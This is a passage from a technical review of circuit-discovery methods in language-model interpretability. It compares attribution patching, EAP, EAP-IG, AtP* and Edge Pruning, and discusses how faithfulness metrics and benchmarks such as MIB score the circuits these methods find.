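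Nanda's post already included this formula, under the name "direct attribution path patching", and a trial of it on pairs of heads in the IOI circuit. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, named it edge attribution patching (EAP), turned it into a circuit-finding algorithm and tested it against ACDC. Hanna and colleagues attribute EAP to Nanda, while *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) attributes it to Syed and his co-authors. Some papers date EAP to 2024 because Syed and colleagues' paper, posted in October 2023, was published in a workshop's proceedings in November 2024.

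The node version of attribution patching resembles HISP, an older pruning score that ACDC was tested against. HISP originally multiplied a head's output by the gradient, which estimates the effect of setting the head to zero. Conmy and colleagues adapted it to corrupted values and observed that the result equals attribution patching except for the absolute value.

EAP grew out of a hackathon prototype by Lucy Farnik, Aaquib Syed, Can Rager and a fourth participant (*arena hackathon attribution patching*). The prototype scored heads instead of edges and found a circuit for IOI in 4.1 seconds, while ACDC had taken 8 minutes on a different graphics processor. At one threshold, the prototype kept 33 heads, including 18 of the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Five of the eight it missed were backup name movers, which contribute little while the name movers are intact.

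### Choosing the circuit, and what it costs

To turn scores into a circuit, Syed and colleagues average them over many prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$. Using the absolute score keeps edges that work against the right answer as well as those that support it. The sorted list also gives a circuit of every size without further computation, whereas ACDC must be rerun for each new threshold. To choose a size, the study of Mamba uses a binary search for the smallest set of top edges that reaches a chosen score, which takes about 15 further runs for 32,491 edges.

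On GPT-2 small, ACDC needs up to 32,491 forward passes for each batch of prompts, while EAP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. The gap widens with model size. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) counts more than 79,000 edges in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, for which EAP would still need only three passes. ACDC needs one pass per edge, as the course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024) state, and the number of edges grows at most with the square of the number of nodes, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues write.

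EAP does not reduce the work of writing prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP needs a corrupted prompt aligned with each clean one, and that these are feasible to write for templated tasks like IOI but much harder to write for natural text or behaviour that takes several steps.

### Results against the hand-found circuits

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, the three language tasks from the ACDC study, and used the same manually found circuits as ground truth. They plotted ROC curves for EAP, ACDC with each task's own metric, and ACDC with KL divergence. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the tasks and the highest average across all three.

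ACDC with KL divergence did better on the remaining task, probably Docstring. In Conmy and colleagues' own tests, ACDC had scored almost perfectly on Docstring, well above its results on the other two tasks.

On IOI, EAP's scores separated the circuit from the rest of the model fairly well, and only six edges outside the hand-found circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. The signal was clearest for the heads that write directly to the output. Edges from the name movers had mostly negative scores, as expected, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, and edges from the negative name movers had mostly positive scores. The scores of edges from earlier classes of heads, such as the induction and S-inhibition heads, centred on zero.

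### Poor estimates and good circuits

EAP's success may not come from accurately approximating the effects that ACDC measures exactly. Syed and colleagues compared exact and estimated effects on Docstring, where the model is small enough to patch every edge. The two were only weakly related, with an $R^2$ of 0.27, which means that a straight-line fit on one explains 27% of the variation in the other. The slope of the line was 0.531, which they take to mean that EAP makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

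The slope is weaker evidence than it seems that the estimates generally exaggerate effects. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.52, so a slope of 0.531 implies that the exact and estimated effects have about the same spread. Scatter alone would produce a slope near one half, even if the estimates had no general tendency to exaggerate. Atkinson and Prakash, however, overstate the disagreement when they describe the two sets of scores as uncorrelated.

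EAP exaggerates the effects of some individual edges. For the worst cases, Syed and colleagues moved the edge gradually from its clean to its corrupted value while recording the metric. The curve started steeply and then flattened, so a linear estimate based on the starting slope was too large. In one case, corrupting the edge raised the logit difference slightly, but EAP predicted a much larger rise. All the cases they examined were edges that start at the embeddings, where Nanda had expected the method to fail. The Docstring result gives little support to his other expectation, that linear estimates would work especially well for single edges because each one is such a small change.

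Estimates this loose can still pick out good circuits, partly because an ROC curve depends only on the order of the edges. Suppose a circuit has three edges with true effects of −1.5, +0.6 and −0.4, while no other edge has an effect above 0.1. Estimates of −0.7, +1.3 and −0.6 would be badly wrong in size and would put the wrong edge first, but the top three would still be the right three. This can explain why EAP does about as well as exact measurement would, but not why it does better than ACDC.

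The metric probably explains some of EAP's lead over ACDC. ACDC never finds the negative name movers when its metric is the logit difference. These heads are part of the circuit found by hand, and EAP can keep them because it ranks by absolute score. There was already a hint of such an advantage in the ACDC study, where HISP, a gradient score on nodes, beat ACDC on both IOI and Greater-Than when the methods used the task metrics. ACDC is stronger with KL divergence, and EAP beat that version on two of three tasks.

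Then there is the target. The hand-found circuits came from studies of attention heads, and Conmy and colleagues had to convert them into lists of edges:

| Task | Edges in the target | How Conmy and colleagues filled in the edges | Score of the target circuit | Score of the full model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IOI | 1,041 | Joined every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all links with MLPs | 3.24 (logit difference) | 4.11 |
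| Greater-Than | 262 | Left out many links into the queries of middle-layer heads, which would have made up over half the circuit | 72% (probability difference) | 84% |
| Docstring | 37 | Used links that the original researchers had suggested but had no software to test | −1.6 (logit difference) | 0.48 |

The IOI target includes many edges that nobody had tested individually, and its MLP links come from a study that had left MLPs out of its search. The Docstring target is worse, because its negative score means that, run alone, it favours wrong argument names over the right one on average. It therefore does not perform the task it is supposed to explain, and a method that found exactly the edges the model relies on would be penalised when scored against it. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect human-found circuits add noise to their comparison, and that the comparison is impossible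 for tasks whose circuits nobody has worked out by hand.

Hanna and colleagues instead measured faithfulness, which requires no target. On IOI with the logit difference, circuits chosen from exact patching scores soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while EAP's levelled off at about 0.6. Better measurements did produce better circuits on this task, one of those where EAP had looked so strong.

Hanna and colleagues also found that scoring edges separately can produce circuits with missing inputs. A high-scoring edge is useless if nothing in the circuit feeds the node it starts from, because that node then receives only corrupted input. On subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb, EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and many of the heads it kept had no inputs. Once these dead ends were removed,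 nothing remained of EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges.

### Why KL divergence gives zero

EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that worked best for ACDC. On the clean run, before any patch, the two sets of predictions being compared are identical and the divergence is 0. Since it can never be negative, 0 is its minimum, and the gradient at a minimum is zero in every direction. The derivative with respect to the logits shows this directly:

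$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G \,\|\, H)}{\partial\, \text{logit}_t(H)} = p_H(t) - p_G(t)$$

When $H$ is the unpatched model, the two probabilities are equal for every token $t$, so every derivative is 0. By the chain rule, the gradient at every node and edge is also 0, so EAP scores them all at 0.

The true effects are not zero. Suppose there are only two possible tokens and patching an edge lowers the probability of the first from 0.9 to 0.6. The divergence rises from 0 to

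$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

All of this increase comes from the curvature terms that the linear estimate drops. (Conmy and colleagues nevertheless report better-than-chance results for HISP with KL divergence, although its formula also takes the gradient at the clean prompt. It is unclear what those rankings reflect.)

Syed and colleagues therefore used each task's own metric throughout. The drawback is that a metric such as logit difference requires someone to name the right and wrong answers in advance, whereas KL divergence applies to any next-token prediction. O'Neill and Bui object that the faster methods keep many of ACDC's weaknesses, including a heavy dependence on the choice of metric. KL divergence has a zero gradient only at the clean run. At the corrupted run, where Nanda took his gradients, the predictions differ from the clean ones, so the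 gradient is not zero. In 2024, Hanna and colleagues made KL divergence usable by taking gradients at points between the two prompts.

### EAP first, then ACDC

Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most of the edges, then running ACDC on those that remain. ACDC's exact measurements can correct cases where EAP overestimated an edge's effect. If EAP reduced GPT-2 small to 1,000 edges, for example, ACDC would need at most 1,000 evaluations instead of 32,491. Nanda had similarly suggested using exact patching to check the top candidates.

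They tried the combination on Docstring with a range of thresholds for each stage, and it recovered the hand-found edges with fewer false positives than EAP alone. This is modest support, because a lenient second stage leaves the first stage's circuit almost unchanged, so the best pair of thresholds could hardly do worse than EAP. The model also had only 1,377 edges, few enough to search with ACDC alone, and the target was the 37-edge circuit that fails at the docstring task.

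The second stage cannot restore an edge that the first has removed, so the first threshold has to be loose. Even a loose threshold can remove edges that matter. In the earlier $\min(1, a + b)$ example, where either of two heads is enough for the answer, the gradient is zero for both. ACDC alone would keep one of them, but EAP ranks both at the bottom and may remove them before ACDC can test them.

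## Repairing the gradient estimate, 2024

A gradient can be close to zero even when the true effect of patching is large. A zero gradient is not always an error, though. When either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, zero is correct, because patching one head alone changes nothing. In 2024 two teams tried to fix the misleading near-zero gradients, one by recomputing part of the model exactly and the other by taking gradients at several points instead of one.

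### Saturation

A sigmoid is an S-shaped function, $\sigma(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the metric is the sigmoid of a node's output, and that output is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. Patching the node lowers the metric from 0.998 to 0.119, an effect of about −0.88. Attribution patching multiplies the change in output, −8, by the slope at 6, which is only 0.0025, and so estimates the effect as −0.02. That score would put the node near the bottom of the ranking even though its output determines the metric.

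An attention head's softmax turns one score per token into weights that add up to 1. If only one token's key changes, that token's weight is a sigmoid of its score, shifted by an amount that depends on the other scores. The head in the example is saturated, meaning that it puts nearly all of its attention, 99.8%, on one token. Patching that token's key would cut its share to 12%, but the gradient estimate is about 98%.

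### Recomputing the attention step

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important nodes that attribution patching ranks too low. They wanted a method that works at scales where patching every node is infeasible. In Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B, a prompt of 1,024 tokens has 2.7 billion neuron nodes, counting each neuron once per token position, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. Their method, AtP*, adds two corrections to attribution patching.

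The first deals with saturated attention. When the patched node is a query or a key, AtP* works out the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. If $A_k$ is the weight on token $k$, the estimate for a query is

$$\text{effect}(n) \approx \sum_k \left(A_k^{\text{patched}} - A_k^{\text{clean}}\right) \frac{\partial M}{\partial A_k}$$

and for a key one also sums over all the queries that read it. If the metric rises by 2 for each unit of attention weight, the key in the example now scores −0.88 × 2 = −1.76, where the plain gradient would give −0.04.

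One attention computation with corrupted queries and clean keys corrects the estimates for all queries. Correcting the keys takes on the order of $T^2$ operations for $T$ tokens, rather than the $T^3$ needed to patch each key separately. This is possible because changing one key leaves the other tokens' attention weights in the same proportions to each other, so a single sigmoid gives the changed key's new weight. Both corrections together take less compute than two forward passes. On a factual-recall prompt in Pythia-12B, one of a family of open models, many of the badly underestimated nodes were queries and keys whose patches changed attention a great deal, and these corrections accounted for most of the improvement among attention nodes.

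### Effects that cancel

The second correction is for nodes that affect the output through several paths, with effects of opposite sign. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a node's direct effect on the output is −2.0 and its indirect effect, through a later layer, is +1.8, for a total of −0.2. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is 10% too large, at +1.98, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of its true size.

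GradDrop breaks up such cancellations. For each layer $\ell$ in turn, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero and computes the attribution estimate again. The node's score combines the results for all $L$ layers:

$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\text{estimate}_\ell(n)\right|$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the node's own layer always gives zero. Suppose the indirect effect in a 12-layer model runs entirely through layer 8. Blocking layer 8 gives −2.0, blocking the node's own layer gives 0, and the other ten runs give −0.02 each, so the score is 2.2/11 = 0.2. This score matches the true size only by coincidence. GradDrop is only meant to rank the node high enough for someone to check it.

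GradDrop requires $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if one reuses intermediate results. Kramár and colleagues offer some evidence that cancellation is the real cause. Of the three neurons in Pythia-12B whose estimates GradDrop improved most, two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, compared with a median of 0.77 for nodes with any direct effect. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation there must have been between indirect paths.

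### Checking the candidates and bounding the misses

Kramár and colleagues made Nanda's suggested final check part of their method by going down the ranking and actually patching each node. That check catches only overestimates, so they designed both corrections to reduce underestimates.

Patching random sets of nodes gives an estimate of how large an effect a missed node could have. Each trial includes every node with a small probability $p$, such as 1% or 3%. If effects add up, the average effect of the trials that include a node, minus the average effect of those that don't, estimates that node's own effect. The same trials provide estimates for all nodes. A statistical test then gives a bound such as "with 99% confidence, no node outside the top 1,024 has an effect larger than this". The bound depends on effects being roughly additive and normally distributed. Where nodes interact in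 pairs, the estimate for a node is off by $p$ times the sum of its interactions.

They tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The nodes were either single neurons or the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads, each at its own token position. They measured how many forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the nodes with the largest true effects, including the compute used for the estimates. The baselines were patching nodes in random order, ranking them by the random-set estimates, and patching them in blocks and then searching the blocks with the largest effects.

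Plain attribution patching beat all the rivals, and AtP* improved on it. AtP* also performed well on a pair of unrelated text snippets, where a patch disturbs far more than a single circuit. GradDrop helped less when averaging over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt. The AtP* paper therefore recommends full AtP* for a single prompt pair, the attention correction alone for attention nodes over many prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many prompts.

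These results concern ranking, and Kramár and colleagues did not report how close the estimated effect sizes come to the true ones. They also did not compare their top nodes with any hand-found circuit. AtP* did notably worse on IOI when they patched clean values into the corrupted run, which they could not satisfactorily explain. For edges, they suggest leaving GradDrop out, since a node's separate edges already show which routes have opposing effects.

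### Averaging gradients along a path

Hanna and colleagues borrowed their fix from research on which input words matter most to a model's prediction. Researchers there had faced the same problem of flat gradients, and in 2017 Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan addressed it with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line between two inputs. Hanna and colleagues applied this method to edge attribution patching (EAP) and called the result EAP-IG.

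One cannot blend two prompts as text, but one can blend their token embeddings. Let $e^{\text{clean}}$ and $e^{\text{corr}}$ be the embeddings of the two prompts. EAP-IG runs the model on $m$ blends of them and averages the gradients at the receiving node:

$$\text{score}(u \to v) = (z_u^{\text{corr}} - z_u^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M\!\left(e^{\text{corr}} + \tfrac{k}{m}\left(e^{\text{clean}} - e^{\text{corr}}\right)\right)$$

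With $m = 1$, the only point is the clean prompt, and the formula is plain EAP. Hanna and colleagues use $m = 5$. If the sigmoid's input changes evenly along the path, its values at the five points are −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6. The sigmoid's average slope at these values is 0.097, which gives an estimate of −0.78.

| Method | Inputs at which it takes the slope | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
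| Exact patching | None | −0.88 |
| Attribution patching | 6 | −0.02 |
| Average of the two ends | −2 and 6 | −0.43 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6 | −0.78 |

With five steps, EAP-IG runs five forward and backward passes on blended prompts, so it is in theory five times slower than EAP. In a later timing on IOI in GPT-2 small, EAP took 12.6 seconds and EAP-IG took 49.7. Integrated gradients usually needs 20 to 300 steps for an accurate result, but EAP-IG found circuits that were about as faithful with three steps as with fifty. Hanna and colleagues suggest that accuracy may not matter much for finding circuits, or that a clean and a corrupted prompt are closer together than a photograph and the black image that researchers often use as its baseline. EAP-IG can also use KL divergence, whose gradient is zero only at the clean prompt.

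They also changed how they build a circuit from the scores. Keeping the top $n$ edges often leaves nodes with no outgoing edges. Their greedy search starts from the logits and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit, so every node has a route to the logits. Some nodes may still have no route from the input, so they prune those.

### Six tasks

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They tested circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges, and went up to 2,000 when none of the smaller circuits was faithful.

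| Task | Clean prompt and its change | EAP-IG against EAP | Exact patching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject–verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet"; "keys" becomes "key" | Far ahead; EAP's circuits are wholly unfaithful below 1,000 edges | Avoids EAP's failure too |
| Hypernymy (naming a category) | "diamonds, and other"; another category's member replaces "diamonds" | Far ahead, and the gap grows with size | Falls short of EAP-IG with KL divergence |
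| Capital–country | "Tirana, the capital of"; "Tirana" becomes "Brasilia" | Ahead by at least 0.2 at every size | No clear lead |
| Greater-Than | Start year changes to 01 | Ahead by about 0.1 for small circuits | No clear lead |
| Gender bias | "The nurse said that"; "nurse" becomes "man" | Similar; both exceed 0.8 | Ahead up to about 500 edges |
| IOI | A third name replaces the repeated one | Both level off near 0.6 | Soon passes 0.8 |

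EAP-IG improved most on tasks where EAP had failed outright. On subject–verb agreement, EAP-IG gives a high score to the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, which EAP had scored too low. On hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness by 2,000 edges, when EAP had reached only about half. Hanna and colleagues are wary of this result, because such a circuit may score well partly by omitting heads that work against the right answer.

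The gradient methods fail most clearly on IOI, but they lag behind exact patching there only when the loss is the logit difference, and EAP-IG with KL divergence does not lag. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where exact patching took too much compute to include, EAP-IG did better than EAP wherever the two visibly differed.

A simpler method, which averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts without using any points between them, came close to EAP-IG. EAP-IG clearly beat it only on subject–verb agreement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from using any gradient beyond the one on the clean prompt. In principle, the intermediate points still matter when the gradient is near zero at both ends. If the corrupted input to the sigmoid were −6 instead of −2, the true effect would be −0.995. Averaging the gradients at the two ends would give an estimate of −0.03, while EAP-IG with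 five steps would give −0.98.

### Why overlap is not enough

Syed and colleagues had judged EAP by how many hand-found edges it recovered. Hanna and colleagues tested whether a circuit found this way also reproduces the model's behavior. They took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit and ran it with the rest of the model corrupted. Its faithfulness was 0%, while the equivalent circuit for Greater-Than scored 51%.

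A circuit can include nearly all the right heads but lack the one connection that supplies their input. Missing that connection barely lowers an overlap score, because it is only one of hundreds of items counted.

The overlap between two tasks' circuits predicts how well one task's circuit will perform the other task more reliably when the overlap is very high or very low than when it is intermediate. Across pairs of tasks, node overlap (the number of shared nodes divided by the number in either circuit) had a correlation of 0.86 with this cross-task performance. Hypernymy and capital–country had an intermediate overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capital–country, but the capital–country circuit reached only 0.2 on hypernymy. No symmetrical measure of overlap could predict both numbers. One reason for the difference is that the hypernymy circuit is much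 larger and so covers more of what other tasks need.

This weakens the 2023 evidence for EAP, but it does not make faithfulness a sufficient test of a circuit. Hanna and colleagues say they could not show that their circuits were complete.

### Better circuits from inexact scores

Hanna and colleagues found mixed evidence that EAP-IG finds better circuits because it measures effects more accurately. Its scores correlate better with exact patching scores than EAP's do, and the correlation is above 0.8 on every task. But its errors are not consistently smaller than EAP's, and the difference is tiny compared with the errors themselves. EAP-IG's ranking agrees less well with the exact ranking than EAP's does over all edges, and agrees better only among the top 50 or so, which matter most for a circuit.

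Part of the explanation may be that EAP-IG estimates a different quantity from the exact patching effect. Averaging the gradient over enough steps would give the exact effect if a single node moved from its corrupted to its clean value while the rest of the prompt stayed fixed. EAP-IG blends the whole prompt, so every node moves at once.

In the example of two interchangeable heads, the metric is $\min(1, a + b)$. As the blend moves from corrupted to clean, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1, and the metric climbs until both reach 0.5. With five steps, the gradient for each head is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three, so EAP-IG scores both heads at −0.4. The exact effect of patching either is 0. EAP-IG is therefore off by 0.4 as an estimate of exact patching, but it finds both heads, which exact patching would miss. AtP*, which estimates the patching effect itself, would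 correctly score both at 0.

### Later corrections

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, observed that the first and last fifths of EAP-IG's straight path often cross flat regions. Their method uses the model's gradients to set the path, so that it avoids these regions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of edges removed, faithfulness rose from 62.4% to 80.1%, but the computation took nearly five times as long. It is doubtful that the scores became more accurate as measurements, because a flat stretch adds nothing to the effect, and a method that samples only the steep part will tend to overstate it.

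Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to curvature in the network downstream of the patched node. They added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion,

$$\text{effect}(n) \approx \delta \cdot \nabla M + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the node's output and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric. One extra backward pass gives the product $H\delta$ without ever computing the whole matrix. This fails when the starting point is very flat, because the curvature there is also small. In the sigmoid example the corrected estimate is still only −0.10. Splitting the patch into five steps and correcting each gives −0.92.

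Their measurements show a similar pattern. The table gives the average error on the five heads or neurons with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
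| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

On factual recall, with a random token as the corruption, no method did well in any model. Zhang and Wang also argue that fixes like AtP*, which correct only the nonlinearity next to the node, are bound to be incomplete. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. But they left AtP* out of their comparison because it scores different kinds of nodes.

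Exactly patching some nodes can also improve the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that on a given prompt many estimates err in the same direction. They patch a small representative sample of neurons, take the median error and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining exact measurements on the top candidates. With 256 exact measurements in a layer of 14,336 neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17–26% lower than when the same computing time went to top candidates alone. In a 32-billion-parameter model, it was 14–18% lower.

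### What better scores leave unsolved

AtP* and its successors reduce measurement error, but the search that follows is still crude. All these methods score each node or edge once, in the intact model, and never update the scores as they build the circuit. In Hanna and colleagues' experiments, exact patching had no measurement error, yet its circuits were no more faithful than EAP-IG's on two tasks and less faithful than the KL version's on hypernymy. A gradient method that estimated individual effects perfectly would produce the same circuits as exact patching. Zhang, Zheng and Wang likewise warn that accurate individual effects do not imply a faithful circuit.

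Kramár and colleagues' bound on missed nodes limits the effect of each node when patched alone, so it does not close this gap. In the example of two interchangeable heads, a random trial changes the metric only if it patches both. With $p$ at 1%, each head would appear to have an effect of about −0.01, although removing the pair takes the metric from 1 to 0.

ACDC updates its measurements as it removes edges, which still gives it an advantage on some tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that EAP-IG needs substantially more edges than ACDC to reach comparable faithfulness.

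The choice of gradient method can also change the circuit almost completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) compared EAP-IG with the simple average of clean and corrupted gradients on IOI in a Llama model. The two circuits had an overlap of 0.071, where 1 means identical. Hanna and colleagues, however, had found the two methods about equally faithful on that task in GPT-2 small.

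Some of this instability comes from the scoring. EAP-IG gives each step along the path equal weight, as if a node's output changed by the same amount at every step. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead weights each gradient by how much the output changes in that step. Circuits found from different samples of the same kind of prompt then agreed with each other at least as well as EAP-IG's, and often better, with similar faithfulness. Rewording the prompts could still change the circuit. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no edges in common, so averaging scores over both groups would combine two mechanisms in one circuit.

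## Testing whether the circuits are right, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 a researcher could extract a circuit from GPT-2 small in under a minute, and get a different one by changing the method, the prompts or the settings. It was harder to choose between these circuits. Overlap with circuits found by hand had proved unreliable as a test, so researchers turned to faithfulness, the share of the model's behaviour that remains when they ablate everything outside the circuit, although this score depends on the ablation method.

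### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices that anyone testing a circuit has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- whether to ablate at every token position or only at some
- whether to corrupt a clean run or restore clean values to a corrupted one
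- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated nodes with mean values, position by position, and reported that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%. Using corrupted values instead of means lowered the score, as did ignoring token positions. Some combinations gave scores below 0%, which means the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The result above 100% is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, which this version tests most directly.

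A circuit's score also depends on whether the results are averaged across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. In an invented example, the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%. A prompt on which the model's difference is close to zero can produce an enormous percentage, and Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands. Scores on more typical prompts also varied widely, so a circuit can match the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

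Other published circuits were just as sensitive. One, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. With corrupted values outside the circuit, it never gave the right sport, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport and that information leaked in. With mean values it did far better. (The researchers who found this circuit only wanted to locate where recall happens, so the low score doesn't refute them.)

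### The test helps define the task

Miller and colleagues argue that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation method. Their example is a compiled model that computes what proportion of the tokens so far are "x". One of its edges carries only token positions. Zero ablation destroys this information, but ablation with a corrupted prompt leaves it unchanged, so the edge belongs in the circuit only under zero ablation.

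Conmy and colleagues searched with corrupted values but compared the results with the circuit that zero ablation requires. Miller and colleagues compared them with the circuit that corrupted values require, and made all the methods score edges. ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP then each recovered both compiled circuits perfectly. ACDC's earlier scores on these models, 0.679 and 0.200, were therefore poor because the search and the reference circuit assumed different kinds of ablation.

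The same ambiguity affects IOI. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include the components the model uses to predict that a name comes next. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only needs the components that determine which name. Both tests are reasonable, but they measure different things, so their faithfulness scores aren't comparable.

### Learning the whole mask at once

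Once researchers have fixed a test, they can optimise a circuit for it directly. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, did this with learned masks like those of Subnetwork Probing, but for edges instead of nodes. Every edge gets a mask $z$ between 0 (corrupted) and 1 (clean). If $y_j$ is the clean output of node $j$ and $\tilde{y}_j$ its corrupted output, node $i$ receives

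$$\sum_{j} \left( z_{ji}\, y_j + (1 - z_{ji})\, \tilde{y}_j \right)$$

The procedure is as follows:

1. Freeze the model's weights, so that only the masks can change.
2. Run the masked model and measure the KL divergence between its predictions and the full model's.
3. Adjust all the masks by gradient descent to reduce this divergence, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges towards a target that rises during training.
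4. Round every mask to 0 or 1, with a cut-off that gives the desired circuit size.

Masking edges takes more memory than masking nodes because each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the model can no longer keep those outputs as one running sum.

Edge Pruning addresses search error by changing many edges together. Two edges may cancel, for example by adding +2 and −2 to the same input on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ACDC may keep both, because it tests edges one at a time and removing either one alone changes the sum. Edge Pruning uses gradient descent, which can lower both masks at the same rate, leaving the sum unchanged while reducing the sparsity penalty.

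Bhaskar and colleagues compared the methods by divergence on IOI in GPT-2 small, with 96.6% of edges removed. Lower divergence is better, and they say guessing between the two names would give 0.69.

| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 18,783 s | Too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 s | 3.78 | 12,260 s |
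| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 2,756 s | 0.20 | 3,042 s |

Edge Pruning does best when there are many prompts, because it takes a fixed number of training steps while EAP scores every prompt. The gap in faithfulness was much smaller on two simpler tasks. The comparison does not include EAP-IG, which appeared at about the same time.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.9 million edges, on true-or-false logic expressions. When the prompt gave instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt gave worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25% for the full model. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 Nvidia H100 processors. They could interpret only a small part of the result.

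A better search can still return an incomplete circuit. The objective rewards small circuits that reproduce the output, so if either of two heads is enough for the answer, a circuit that omits one of them scores better. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves warn that a perfectly faithful circuit can misrepresent the model's computation.

### A common benchmark

The circuit track of MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, applies the same test to every method. The four models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are IOI, addition, subtraction, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and easy and hard sets of school science questions. The benchmark uses only the twelve model-task pairs in which the model answers at least 75% of prompts correctly.

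Each method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges, and corrupted values replace everything outside them. The full model counts as the tenth size. If $F(s)$ is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a share $s$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(s)\,ds \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(s)|\,ds$$

Faithfulness is known only at the ten sizes, so *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) estimates each area by adding up the areas of nine strips. Each strip is as wide as the gap between two neighbouring sizes and as tall as the average faithfulness at those two sizes.

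The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve. Higher is better, and a circuit can raise its score by outperforming the model. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. Zero is best, and outperforming the model makes a circuit's score worse.

These areas give little weight to small circuits. The range from 50% of the edges to the full model gets half the weight, while circuits with under 1% of the edges, the only ones a person could hope to read, get less than a hundredth. Circuits that did nothing at any of the nine sizes would still have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random circuits have CMDs of 0.68 to 0.75.

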